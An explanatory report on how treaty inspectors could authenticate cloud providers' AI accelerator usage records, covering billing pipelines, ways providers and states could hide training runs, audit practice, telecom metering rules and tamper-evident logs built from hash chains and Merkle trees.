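# Authenticating cloud providers' usage records for foreign treaty inspectors

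## What a cloud usage record is and what authenticating it means

In a cloud usage record, a company that rents out computing power states which customer or job used which chips, when and for how long. Companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba record this continuously because they bill from it. The chips that matter for artificial intelligence are accelerators, such as GPUs and TPUs, which do the parallel arithmetic of AI models. Developers train the largest models on thousands of accelerators at once, for weeks or months.

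These records interest people who think about arms control for AI because a treaty might forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had carried one out. Providers already hold a rough account of how much computation each customer could have performed. But the inspectors would be foreign staff of an international body, reading accounts they did not write, and the inspected side (the provider, together with its customer and government where they collude) might want to mislead them. Technical papers call the inspectors the "verifier" and the inspected side the "prover". Authenticating a usage record, in the full sense that inspectors need, means establishing that it came from its stated source, that nobody has altered it, that it was true when made and that it belongs to a complete set.

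No known agreement gives foreign inspectors a right to such records. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, still treats a US-China oversight treaty as hypothetical. The closest thing to a negotiation is the AI dialogue that the two countries announced in September 2026. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a channel for AI-related incidents and a further round in November. In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent reported an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military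 SI*, no written statement from the talks contained this understanding, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. None of these subjects includes access to data centres or their records. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US export rule of November 2026, under which the Commerce Department expects exporters of advanced chips to obtain and keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers. The rule is a unilateral condition of sale concerned with who those customers are, and two Chinese ministries oppose it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

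### From the chip to the invoice

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) was an early survey of what providers could do for AI regulators. At the time, no major provider had published its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use, so any account of these procedures is partly a reconstruction.

In an invented example, a drug company, account 4471, asks for 512 accelerators for three days from midnight on 1 March. The scheduler, the program that assigns machines, finds 64 free nodes (single computers in the data centre, here with eight accelerators each) and writes an event with the account, the node numbers and the start time. It writes another when the customer returns the nodes. During the rental, counters on each chip tally activity such as instructions executed, and software on the node may read them at intervals. The metering system gathers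 the events and readings, pairs starts with ends, and writes the usage record: account 4471, 512 accelerators, hall B, 1 March 00:00 to 4 March 00:00. The rental totals 512 × 72 = 36,864 chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one accelerator allocated for one hour. A pricing program then applies the contract. At $2 a chip-hour, the billing record comes to $73,728 before any discount, and the invoice adds that sum to the month's other charges.

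This charge need not depend on the chip counters. Heim and colleagues describe billing by how long nodes are allocated, in periods of seconds to hours for on-demand nodes and days to months for reserved nodes. So 512 accelerators that sit idle for three days can produce the same usage record as 512 running at full load for the same time.

A false value can enter at every stage.

| Stage | What it produces | How a person or program could change it |
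|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | Instructions executed, memory traffic | Altered firmware or driver software returns a different number |
| Scheduler | Account, nodes, start and end times | An operator starts a job outside the scheduler, or files it under a maintenance account |
| Metering system | The usage record | A rule in the code drops, merges or reassigns events |
| Storage | The copy on file | A database administrator edits or deletes entries |
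| Pricing | The billing record and invoice | Staff apply a credit or special price, so that the charge stops tracking the hours |
| Export | The copy for inspectors | A script filters the entries on their way out |

How early in the metering process a change occurs affects whether an auditor can detect it. If an administrator edits the stored usage record in May, the invoice from March still shows the old hours, and an auditor of the metering system could find the mismatch. If an operator starts a job outside the scheduler, there is no event to meter, and every later stage can work as designed and still give a wrong total. An edit is not suspicious in itself. Providers have to correct clock errors and refund customers for outages, so a set of records with no corrections would be odd.

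### What providers know about their customers

Heim and colleagues also used privacy policies, other public sources and conversations with large and small companies to list the data providers hold. They marked which items a customer could falsify.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
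| Billing | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster (linked nodes) | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes, to keep the service healthy | In part, by reshaping the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node | Accelerator core use, memory bandwidth | Some do | In part, in the same way |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

The billing data alone allow an estimate of the most that the customer could have computed, which Heim and colleagues call a compute budget. It is the peak speed of the allocated accelerators multiplied by the hours and by an assumed utilisation (the share of peak speed that real work achieves). The customer may have used this budget for one large training run, twenty small ones, or serving a finished model to the public, and the allocation looks the same in each case.

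Cluster and node data narrow this down. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out by its tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant load, regular patterns of traffic between nodes and little contact with the internet. Experiments give some support for sorting jobs this way. On a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs, a classifier told apart AI workloads of ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. But Heim and colleagues caution against relying on such results, because researchers in this field mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations, and even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means a false report to a regulator. Jobs are even harder to classify when customers disguise them.

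The provider cannot see the customer's code, data or purpose. The 36,864 chip-hours of account 4471 might have gone into a protein model or a chatbot, and the drug company's name on the account doesn't show which. Providers commit not to look at customers' data unless the customer permits it, the law compels it or keeping the cluster running requires it.

The last column of the list is about customers, which limits the list's use for a treaty. Heim and colleagues treat the provider as an intermediary, much like a bank that checks its clients on behalf of the authorities, and for that purpose it helps that customers can hardly alter the billing data. Foreign inspectors also have to suspect the provider. The recorded hours are in the provider's own database, where it can alter them more easily than almost anything else.

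### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most proposals for making such records trustworthy borrow from cryptography, and the pieces they borrow are simple enough to describe without the mathematics.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public algorithm computes from a file of any length, and it serves as the file's fingerprint. With the common algorithm SHA-256, the string is usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing "512" to "511" in a usage record gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string, or to work back from the string to the file. But usage records are short and predictable, so someone who had the hash could try every plausible combination of customer, chip count and times until one matched. The sender therefore adds a long random number to the record before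 hashing it, and keeps that number on file.

A digital signature ties a record to a key. The provider keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes the signature from the private key and the record, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. The check identifies only the key, not where it was kept, which could be inside the metering system or on a manager's laptop. Engineers therefore use the term "root of trust" for the key, component or organisation that must be trustworthy for a signature to mean anything. A signature also doesn't reliably show when a record was signed, because a provider can sign an entry in June that is dated March.

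A commitment fixes the contents of the records as of a given date. At the end of March, the provider hashes the month's records and gives the hash to the inspectors, who learn nothing from it about the customers. If they ask for the records in June, the provider has to produce files that give the same hash. Harack describes commitments as a way to identify data securely without revealing any of it. The main benefit for inspectors is that a provider that means to lie about March must decide how by the end of March, before it knows which entries anyone will ask about or what other evidence will turn up. Tamper-evident logs apply the same idea to a long series of entries, so that anyone who holds the earlier commitments can detect a later change or deletion.

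### Source, integrity, truth and completeness

In ordinary computing, authenticating a message means checking who sent it and whether anyone changed it on the way. Treaty inspectors need to make both checks on a usage record, and two more. Suppose an entry records that account 4471 used 512 accelerators on certain days. Inspectors have to establish the entry's source (whether it came from the provider's metering system or someone typed it up for the visit) and its integrity, meaning that no one has changed it since it was written. They also have to establish its truth, meaning that 512 accelerators really worked for that customer on those days. Finally, they need to know that the records are complete, meaning that no entry is missing and all use of the chips was recorded.

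Suppose the provider writes and signs the entry on 4 March and gives the inspectors its hash the same day. When they ask for the entry in June, the signature is valid under the provider's public key, which confirms the source, and the hash matches the one they have held since March, which confirms integrity. But account 4471 had 768 accelerators, and the metering code was programmed to cap its entries at 512. The true figure was 55,296 chip-hours, so the entry is a third too low. In the same three days, an operator manually started a job on another 2,000 accelerators outside the scheduler, and no entry exists for it. The inspectors' two checks can't detect either problem, because they would have given the same results if the provider had been honest.

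A true record can also fail an integrity check. Suppose a clerk notices in April that a node's clock was an hour fast and corrects the March entry. The entry is now true, but it fails the hash check. Good practice is to leave the old entry in place and add a correction beside it. Even so, a failed check is a reason to ask questions before concluding that anyone cheated.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use different terms for the distinction between truth and completeness. They separate checking that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared use can take place in unexplained capacity at a known data centre or in a data centre that nobody has reported. Usage records can help inspectors check a known site through what is now called compute accounting, which means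 showing that declared, permitted uses explain all of the site's chip-hours. (Heim and colleagues use the same phrase for the smaller task of estimating how much computation one customer consumed.) One site's records contain nothing about a data centre that the inspectors don't know exists.

### Who might be lying

How hard it is to establish any of this depends on how many people are in on the deception.

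A provider acting alone controls the scheduler, the metering system, the databases, the signing keys and physical access to the data halls. Everyone else is honest, so customers keep their own invoices and job logs, the electricity company reports true figures, and the host government will act if the inspectors bring it evidence. To avoid detection, the provider has to make its false entries consistent with documents that others hold.

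If the provider colludes with its customer, that comparison is much less useful, because both sets of books contain the same false entry and the bank transfer agrees with it. This is a realistic concern. Heim and colleagues point out that some AI firms run their own data centres, and that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with the hyperscalers, the largest providers. A company that trains a model on its own chips is both provider and customer, and there may never have been an invoice to compare. Inspectors then have to rely on evidence from outside the deal, which can come from the electricity grid, the chip vendor, the tax office or staff who are willing to talk.

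A provider acting with its host government can suppress most of those as well. The state can pressure the auditors it licenses and the grid operator, make it a crime for staff to speak to foreigners, and delay an inspector's visa. It can also have an intelligence service attack the hardware. One target is confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets computations run on private data without exposing them. Harack warns that its makers did not design it to withstand great powers, and that it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it. A provider backed by its government is the opponent that matters most between rival states, since each government mainly wants to know what the other is doing. Baker and colleagues look for methods that work even against states determined to conceal a violation. They conclude that states could eventually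 have such methods, but that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested.

A customer can deceive an honest provider by giving a false name or splitting one run across several accounts. The remedy for this separate problem is the provider's own checks, which inspectors can rely on only once they have some reason to trust the provider.

### A site with 20,000 accelerators

Some round numbers show how much there is to hide and where it could go. A site with 20,000 accelerators has 20,000 × 24 × 30 = 14.4 million chip-hours to give out in a 30-day month, and 43.2 million in 90 days. Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, an operation being a single multiplication or addition. The provider puts 2,000 accelerators to work for 90 days on a run that it does not declare. The run takes 4.32 million chip-hours, or 10% of the site's capacity. Assume that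 each accelerator can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the job achieves 40% of that speed. Then the total is

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

or six times the limit. At half the assumed utilisation it would still be three times the limit. The run passes 10²⁴ operations after about two weeks. A more patient provider could get there with far fewer chips: about 320 accelerators, 1.6% of the site, reach the limit in the full 90 days. Inspectors who can account for 95% of a site's chip-hours would catch the larger run and could miss the smaller one altogether.

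The provider can hide the 1.44 million chip-hours that the larger run uses each month in several ways. It can leave them out of its usage records, so that the month's entries add up to 12.96 million, and say that a tenth of the chips were idle or under repair. The records are then incomplete, though each entry may be true. The provider can instead enter the hours under a harmless label, such as a weather model for an affiliated company, which makes the total right but the entry false. Or it can spread the hours over its other customers by raising each of their entries by a ninth. The total is again right, but the customers' invoices show fewer hours than the usage records do, unless the provider also pads the invoices and the customers are willing to pay them.

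## The case for audited business records

When outsiders need to rely on a company's figures, they usually send in an auditor. A treaty body could do the same with usage records, without waiting for new chips or cryptography. Inspectors would ask for the records providers already keep, and independent accountants and engineers would test the metering system that produces them.

Heim and colleagues see two roles for providers. As record keepers, providers would preserve the data they already collect and hand it over when the law requires. As verifiers, they would also investigate, for example by checking whether a customer's actual use fits its declaration that it trained several small models rather than one large one. Airlines and telephone companies already do similar work for governments. A company that trains models on its own machines would also count as a provider, so it couldn't avoid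 these duties by calling the work internal.

For inspectors who suspect the provider itself, the main argument for using audited business records is that it is hard for a company to falsify its own records for long.

### Why a false business record is hard to keep up

Suppose the provider understates the drug company's rental by cutting the usage record from 512 accelerators to 384. The entry shows 27,648 chip-hours, worth $55,296, but the customer received an invoice for $73,728 and paid it. The $18,432 difference is in the provider's bank account and the customer's books. The provider has to record it as income from something else, or its revenue and tax accounts won't match its bank statements. Overstating the rental is no easier, because the customer will dispute the bill.

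Falsifying usage records for the 90 days of a training run takes several people, any of whom might reveal it. An engineer has to change the metering code, someone in finance has to record the surplus elsewhere in the accounts, and the company's outside auditor has to miss the discrepancy or keep quiet.

The records also cover the period before the treaty, when the provider had no reason to mislead inspectors. If these earlier records show 4% of a site's chips idle or under repair in a normal month, the provider would need to explain a jump to 14% after the treaty takes effect. The method is also cheap because the provider has already paid for the meters and databases.

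All of this works best for hours that somebody paid for, which leaves out a provider's undeclared jobs for itself.

### What the auditor does

An auditor of a metering system would begin with its controls, the procedures meant to prevent or reveal errors. One control might require two engineers to approve every change to the metering code. The auditor would check a sample of the quarter's changes for the second approval, try to edit a stored usage record from an ordinary staff account, and ask who can start a job outside the scheduler. Reading the changes themselves, not just the approvals, could also reveal a line of code that caps entries at 512 accelerators.

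Next, the auditor tests the records with a known workload by renting accelerators under a name the provider doesn't recognise, running a job of known size and timing it independently. Sixty-four accelerators running for ten hours should produce a record of 640 chip-hours. A job this small would miss the cap, so the auditor has to try large rentals too. At $2 a chip-hour, 768 accelerators for one hour cost $1,536, which is little for a treaty body. With the provider's knowledge, the auditor can also have an operator start a job by hand to see whether anything records it. Neither test shows that the system treats every account as it treated the auditor's, because code that exempts a short list of accounts would pass both.

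Reconciliation means checking that separate sets of figures agree. The auditor multiplies the recorded hours by the contract prices, compares the result with the invoices, and traces the invoices to the bank statements and the revenue in the annual accounts. An auditor who starts from the usage records and looks for matching payments can find false entries but not missing ones. Finding missing use requires compute accounting, which starts from the list of installed accelerators. Because idle chips bring in no revenue, an auditor doing an ordinary revenue audit has little reason to go that far.

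The auditor also writes to customers and asks what they rented and paid. International auditing standards require auditors to keep control of these letters, so that the company under audit cannot choose the addresses or answer the letters itself.

### The reports that providers already commission

Large cloud providers already pay outside auditors to report on their controls. In the United States these are called SOC 1 reports (for System and Organization Controls), and the corresponding international standard is ISAE 3402. The reports exist because a provider's systems can affect its customers' financial statements. One auditor examines the controls and reports to all customers, because the provider would receive thousands of auditors if each customer sent its own.

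The provider's management describes the system, sets the objectives its controls should meet and declares that the controls meet them. The auditor then gives an opinion. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures.

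The provider appoints and pays the auditor and chooses which services the audit covers, so it can leave out metering. Normally only the provider, its customers and their auditors may read the report, so inspectors would need permission to see it. More seriously, the auditor's opinion covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts. If a tenth of a site's accelerators ran an undeclared job for the provider, no customer's accounts would be wrong, and an honest auditor could still give a clean opinion.

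A treaty could instead let the international body appoint the auditor and set its own objective, such as that every chip-hour at the site has an entry in the usage records. The auditor would use the same techniques, but no provider commissions a report on such an objective as part of its normal business.

### Britain's approval scheme for telephone meters

Telephone customers cannot check the length of every call, so Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, requires larger companies to get approval for their metering and billing systems. Ofcom's *Metering and billing* (2023) sets the threshold at £55 million in relevant annual turnover and lists three approval bodies that carry out the audits, each accredited by the national accreditation service.

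Ofcom's *Metering and Billing Direction* sets out the procedure. The company writes a description of its system and of the risks to accuracy, clear enough for a technically competent outsider to understand, and a plan for measuring errors. It must give the approval body access to all the people, locations, equipment and data that the body needs. The approval body reviews the design, checks that staff follow the procedures, and studies a rolling twelve months of error measurements, though six months may be enough for a first approval. After approval, the company reports its results every month, gives notice of any serious failure within five working days of finding it, and renews its certificate at least every three years.

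The limits for individual calls and data sessions are tight. The last column applies them, by analogy, to the drug company's three-day rental.

| Quantity | Ofcom's tolerance | Equivalent for the rental |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 second or 0.01%, whichever is looser | 26 seconds in 72 hours |
| Data volume | 100 kB or 0.01%, whichever is looser | None |
| Time of day | 1 second | 1 second |
| Number of events | 0.004% | One rental in 25,000 |
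| Charge | 0.1p or 0.01%, whichever is looser | $7.37 on $73,728 |

An error of 0.01% across the 20,000-accelerator site would be 1,440 chip-hours a month, equivalent to two accelerators running continuously. The hidden run of 2,000 accelerators is a thousand times larger. Imprecise metering is therefore unlikely to defeat an audit, even if cloud providers could not quite match the British figures. In Ofcom's *Review of the Metering and Billing Direction*, telephone companies and approval bodies reported that those limits were not achievable for large business customers, because of the volume of traffic, or for wholesale services. Volume should matter less for large accelerator rentals, which are few and long.

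The scheme also partly addresses the problem of who picks the auditor. Each company chooses its approval body, but only from those Ofcom has appointed, and it needs Ofcom's agreement to switch. Ofcom says this condition is meant to stop companies from changing auditors to escape poor results. An international body could keep a similar list of appointed auditors.

Ofcom's rules on missing usage are less encouraging for a treaty. The rules against undercharging are voluntary for services sold to the public, although those against overcharging are compulsory. For wholesale services both are compulsory, partly because a reseller loses income when the network fails to record its customers' calls. Auditors can check for undercharging. TUV SUD BABT (2025), one of the approval bodies, certified an Isle of Man telephone company's system with undercharging explicitly in scope. But a telephone company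 shares the auditor's interest in finding unbilled calls, whereas a provider with a secret training run would be working against the auditor.

### American officials and foreign data centres

US export controls are probably the nearest thing to a working system in which foreign officials read a data centre's records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, can grant foreign operators that apply the status of Data Center Validated End User, which spares them a separate licence for each shipment of advanced chips. In return, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Under the programme's rules, they must also accept on-site reviews by US officials. However, the inventory logs only list the chips on the site and don't record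 who used them.

There seem to be no published findings from such reviews. The public evidence on inspections under export controls is discouraging. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used non-working replicas to stand in for servers already shipped there. The replicas had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, so matching serial numbers to a list would not have been enough to detect them. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of the people who meet them, test that the equipment works and examine the stickers for tampering.

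Avellar and Grunewald also propose a "compute provisioning audit" of usage itself. The provider would use its allocation logs and billing records to calculate the operations available to each customer, check the sum against total billed accelerator-hours, and send a report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. Providers would need to share information with one another, since a customer could split its work among several of them. As of July 2026, this was only a proposal, and no system existed for accrediting such auditors. US export rules also did not directly regulate cloud access, so in most cases there was no limit to audit against.

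In their scheme, the provider carries out all four steps. They rate the method "medium" in effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated actor has ways around it, and they concede that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting documents that the inspected company could falsify. They argue that each check makes evasion more expensive and that the costs add up. This argument is reasonable when the opponent is a smuggler who has to make a profit, but much weaker when it is a government that will pay whatever concealment costs.

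### When the customer keeps a meter too

A customer does not have to rely on the provider's meter. In bilateral accounting, the customer and the provider each measure the same consumption and compare results. *A Peer to Peer Protocol for Online Dispute Resolution over Storage Consumption* (Mihoob and Molina-Jimenez, 2009) presents a way to resolve differences between the two measurements automatically, using online storage as its example. Both sides run software that intercepts every upload and records its size and time, and both convert these readings into totals using the same published formula.

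At the end of each accounting period, the provider sends a signed total, and the customer's software compares it with its own. If the gap exceeds an agreed amount, the two systems exchange the start and end times they used, because a few minutes' difference moves some uploads into another period. If the totals still differ, the systems allow for the time data spends in transit, since a file sent just before midnight can arrive just after it and be recorded on different days by the two parties. People take over any remaining dispute. Both parties keep signed copies, so neither can later deny what it reported. Mihoob and Molina-Jimenez presented this as work in progress and assumed a service that only accepts uploads. The same comparison would be simple for accelerators, because each side only has to count nodes and hours.

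Large customers have done something similar in practice, though with less independence. *HEPCloud, a New Paradigm for HEP Facilities* (2017) describes how Fermilab, a US particle-physics laboratory, metered the machines it rented from Amazon. Every hour, a program recorded how many machines of each type were running, under which account and at what price. Separate software read the billing data and raised an alarm if Fermilab was spending too fast. But the hourly program took its figures from Amazon's monitoring interface, so an error there would have appeared in both Fermilab's and Amazon's records, and comparing them would not have revealed it. A customer's meter is independent only if it takes its readings from something the customer controls, such as the job itself.

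*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) extends the idea to language-model services, which charge by the token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A request may pass from the user to an agent (a program that acts for the user), then to a broker that picks a model, and then to the provider that runs it. Any of them could add calls, bill one twice or report too many tokens. In the paper's system, TokenProv, both parties sign a record of each handover between agent, broker and provider, and both keep a copy. The provider also signs a receipt for each call, which gives the token count and charge and is tied to evidence about the computation. The auditor checks that every call the provider accepted has exactly one receipt, then recalculates the bill. If the broker leaves out a receipt, another party's copy of the handover record can reveal the gap.

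Du and colleagues attacked the system with false records that carried valid signatures. It rejected all 1,600 attempts, while a simpler system that only signed individual records accepted the first attempt in each of 100 series. The protocol's own work during a request took 54 to 66 milliseconds. The tests used a prototype with all the roles on one server. The cryptographic proofs the researchers timed covered the charge calculation and some links between records, but not the model's whole computation.

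The collusion tests matter most for a treaty. When the agent, broker and provider agreed on a consistent false history, the auditor accepted it in all 500 trials. It also accepted the history in all 500 trials where only the agent and broker colluded to hide a call. Du and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the evidence submitted. TokenProv can expose a missing call if someone who holds a signed trace of that call is willing to produce it.

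### Under-reporting with the customer's consent

Commercial safeguards mostly protect against figures that are too high. For example, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Shanghai company, describes a metering system for scattered data centres that caps the hours a site can bill at what its hardware could physically deliver. At the test site, 59.5 standard units of capacity, multiplied by 720 hours and by 78%, gave a cap of about 33,400 unit-hours, and the site billed 33,000. The cap stops a provider from selling hours it did not have, but it does not catch a provider that leaves a hidden run out of its records, because that provider reports less than its site could deliver.

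In an ordinary billing dispute, a total that both sides accept is good evidence because the customer wants a low figure and the provider wants a high one. In a hidden training run, both want a low figure. The customer will not complain about an invoice that is too small, and giving it a second meter only produces a second false record. Bilateral accounting would therefore mislead inspectors who take agreement as proof.

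Some people outside the deal care about missing income, especially shareholders and tax officials. If an outside customer paid $2 a chip-hour for the hidden run, its 4.32 million chip-hours would bring in $8.64 million, which a tax inspector might find. If the provider is training its own model, there is no sale and so no missing income. Depreciation would not reveal the run either, because accelerators lose book value at the same rate whether they are used or idle.

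### Wirecard and the forged confirmations

Auditors can also fail at the work they are trained for. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet, about a quarter of the total, probably did not exist. The money was supposed to be in accounts a trustee held for the company, first in Singapore and later at two banks in the Philippines. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years. According to the Financial Times, EY went about three years without asking the Singapore bank directly for the balances, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. For the 2019 audit, EY received documents that appeared to come from the Philippine banks, but both banks said the documents were forged and Wirecard was not a client.

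Ordinary audit work would have caught this earlier. EY could have written to the Singapore bank at an address it had found itself, and insisted on a direct reply. It could also have asked Wirecard to transfer part of the money to an account in Germany, which Wirecard could not have done because the money didn't exist.

If a provider claims that 2,000 accelerators are idle, inspectors could similarly ask to run their own job on them within the hour. A provider that is secretly using those chips would have to refuse or interrupt its run. This is a stronger test than any letter, but it is not conclusive, because developers routinely save the state of a training run and could resume it after the inspectors finished.

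The case also weakens the argument that falsifying records would require too many people. Wirecard had thousands of employees, and in 2022 Munich prosecutors charged three former managers over the fraud. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, has denied wrongdoing. A few people in the right positions may be able to falsify accounts if everyone else sees only part of them.

### How the method fares against the three opponents

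A provider acting alone risks exposure if it hides the training run by padding other customers' entries, because honest customers would confirm the lower figures on their invoices. If it records the hours as work on a weather model for an affiliated company, the auditor can look for the contract, the payment and someone who used the forecasts. Its safest course is to report the accelerators as idle, because nothing in the business records contradicts that. The auditor then has to hope for a trace in the controls, such as a job that an operator started by hand, or look beyond the records to the chips and their power use.

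If the customer colludes with the provider, its confirmation is worthless as evidence. The supposed weather model will have a contract, a paid invoice and someone to answer questions. Auditors can still test the controls and compare the deal with the customer's size and line of business. These checks can pick out transactions to investigate, but they prove little about what ran on the chips, and a well-prepared provider and customer would probably pass them.

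The host government can take away the auditor's independence, and it decides which papers may leave the country. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the US audit regulator from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audited companies listed in New York. They granted access in 2022, after Congress passed a law threatening to remove those companies from American exchanges. A government may also shield a company without taking part in fraud. In 2019, after the Financial Times reported suspicions about Wirecard's accounts, the German financial regulator banned bets against the company's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. If a state is helping to conceal a run, inspectors should expect the invoices, tax returns and audit opinions to agree, and should give that agreement almost no weight.

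## The case for tamper-evident logs

Auditors usually arrive months after the events they examine. By then a dishonest provider, or a government pressuring an honest one, has had time to falsify the records consistently. A tamper-evident log denies them that time by requiring the provider to give inspectors a cryptographic commitment to its records every hour or every day, while the work is still going on.

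Suppose inspectors announce in June that they suspect a forbidden training run in March, and a ministry tells the provider to remove any trace of the run from its records before the inspectors arrive. If the records are in an ordinary database, an administrator can do that in an afternoon. If the provider has been sending commitments since January, the administrator can still edit the entries, but the inspectors will find out that someone did. That gives the provider a good reason to refuse the ministry, because inspectors who had only suspected a training run would now have proof of tampering.

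### Chaining the entries together

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook. An inventor fills its numbered, sewn-in pages in order, so nobody can slip in a page later without leaving a mark. Their solution was to link each record to the one before it. In its simplest form, called a hash chain, the provider hashes every new entry together with the previous hash:

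Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ ‖ Xₙ)

Here Xₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means writing one thing after the other. Each hash depends on every entry so far. If someone alters entry 5, every hash from C₅ onwards changes, and anyone who kept the original C₁₀₀₀ can detect the alteration by recalculating the chain.

Haber and Stornetta described a time-stamping service with many clients, each of whom kept a certificate containing part of the previous client's request. The service could not backdate a document, because clients already held the certificates for that period. The only fraud they found still possible was to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. This is much easier for a provider that keeps its own usage log, since it writes every link itself. It could discard the March chain in June and compute a new one within minutes.

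A chain therefore binds the provider only once somebody else holds a recent hash. A company called Surety has run a chain on these principles since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of its current hash printed in the New York Times. If Surety altered entries made before a hash was printed, the chain would no longer match the newspaper copies.

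A time stamp normally proves only that a document existed by a certain date, because its author may have written it long before. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that a telephone switch could require information from the last call before connecting the next one, which would establish both the earliest and latest time each call could have taken place. A cloud scheduler could similarly require the hash of the previous log entry before starting a job. That would tie the record to the event, at least for jobs that go through the scheduler.

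### Keys that the machine replaces

Someone who steals a signing key can normally sign false entries with any date. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposed a way to protect the entries written before the theft.

In their scheme, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute a checksum over the hash chain, hashes the key to get the next one, and permanently erases the old one. Nobody can produce a checksum without its key. An intruder who takes over after entry 1,000 finds only the key for entry 1,001. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys and forge the earlier checksums. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can compute all the others and check the whole log.

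Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an attacker controls the machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants, and that cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting entries. It can only ensure that the trusted machine detects the deletion when the two machines next communicate.

Under a treaty, the likely attacker owns the machine from the first day. An engineer who secretly copied the starting key could regenerate every later key and rewrite any entry the inspectors had no commitment for. The scheme is useful against a later attacker, such as an intelligence service that seizes the metering system in June, provided that the machine erased its keys in March. Inspectors who held the starting key could also forge entries and read encrypted ones, which few providers would accept. Ordinary signatures avoid this problem. Each day the provider's software can create a new pair of keys, sign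 the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key.

### Short proofs from a large log

Checking a hash chain requires going through every link, which is awkward for the 20,000-accelerator site if its log has one entry per accelerator per hour, including idle hours. A 30-day month then has 14.4 million entries. To tie one entry to the month's final hash, the provider would have to send half of the month's hashes on average. At 32 bytes each, these 7.2 million hashes come to 230 megabytes.

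A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. In a log of eight entries, the provider hashes each entry and then hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on), which leaves four hashes. It hashes those in pairs to get two, then hashes the two together to get the root. The root, the number of entries, the time and the provider's signature make up the tree head, which is the commitment the inspectors receive.

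To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the provider sends the entry and an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The inspectors hash entry 3, combine the result with each of the three in turn, and compare the final hash with the root they hold. The other entries appear only as hashes, so the inspectors learn nothing about the customers in them.

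Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty-three levels hold 2²³, or about 8.4 million, entries, which is too few for the month's 14.4 million, but 24 levels hold about 16.8 million. An inclusion proof for any of the month's entries therefore takes 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes.

Inclusion proofs don't stop the provider from changing earlier entries each time it issues a new tree head. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a short proof that a later version of a log contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the inspectors received one tree head when the log had four entries and another when it had eight. The old root covers entries 1 to 4, so it is also the hash of the new tree's left half. The provider sends the hash covering entries 5 to 8, and the inspectors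 check that the two hashes combine to give the new root. When the old entries don't exactly fill the left half of the new tree, this consistency proof can need more hashes, but never more than two per level. For the month's log, the maximum is 48 hashes, or 1,536 bytes.

In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, an inclusion proof from a log of 80 million events was about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, and the example site produces fewer than six.

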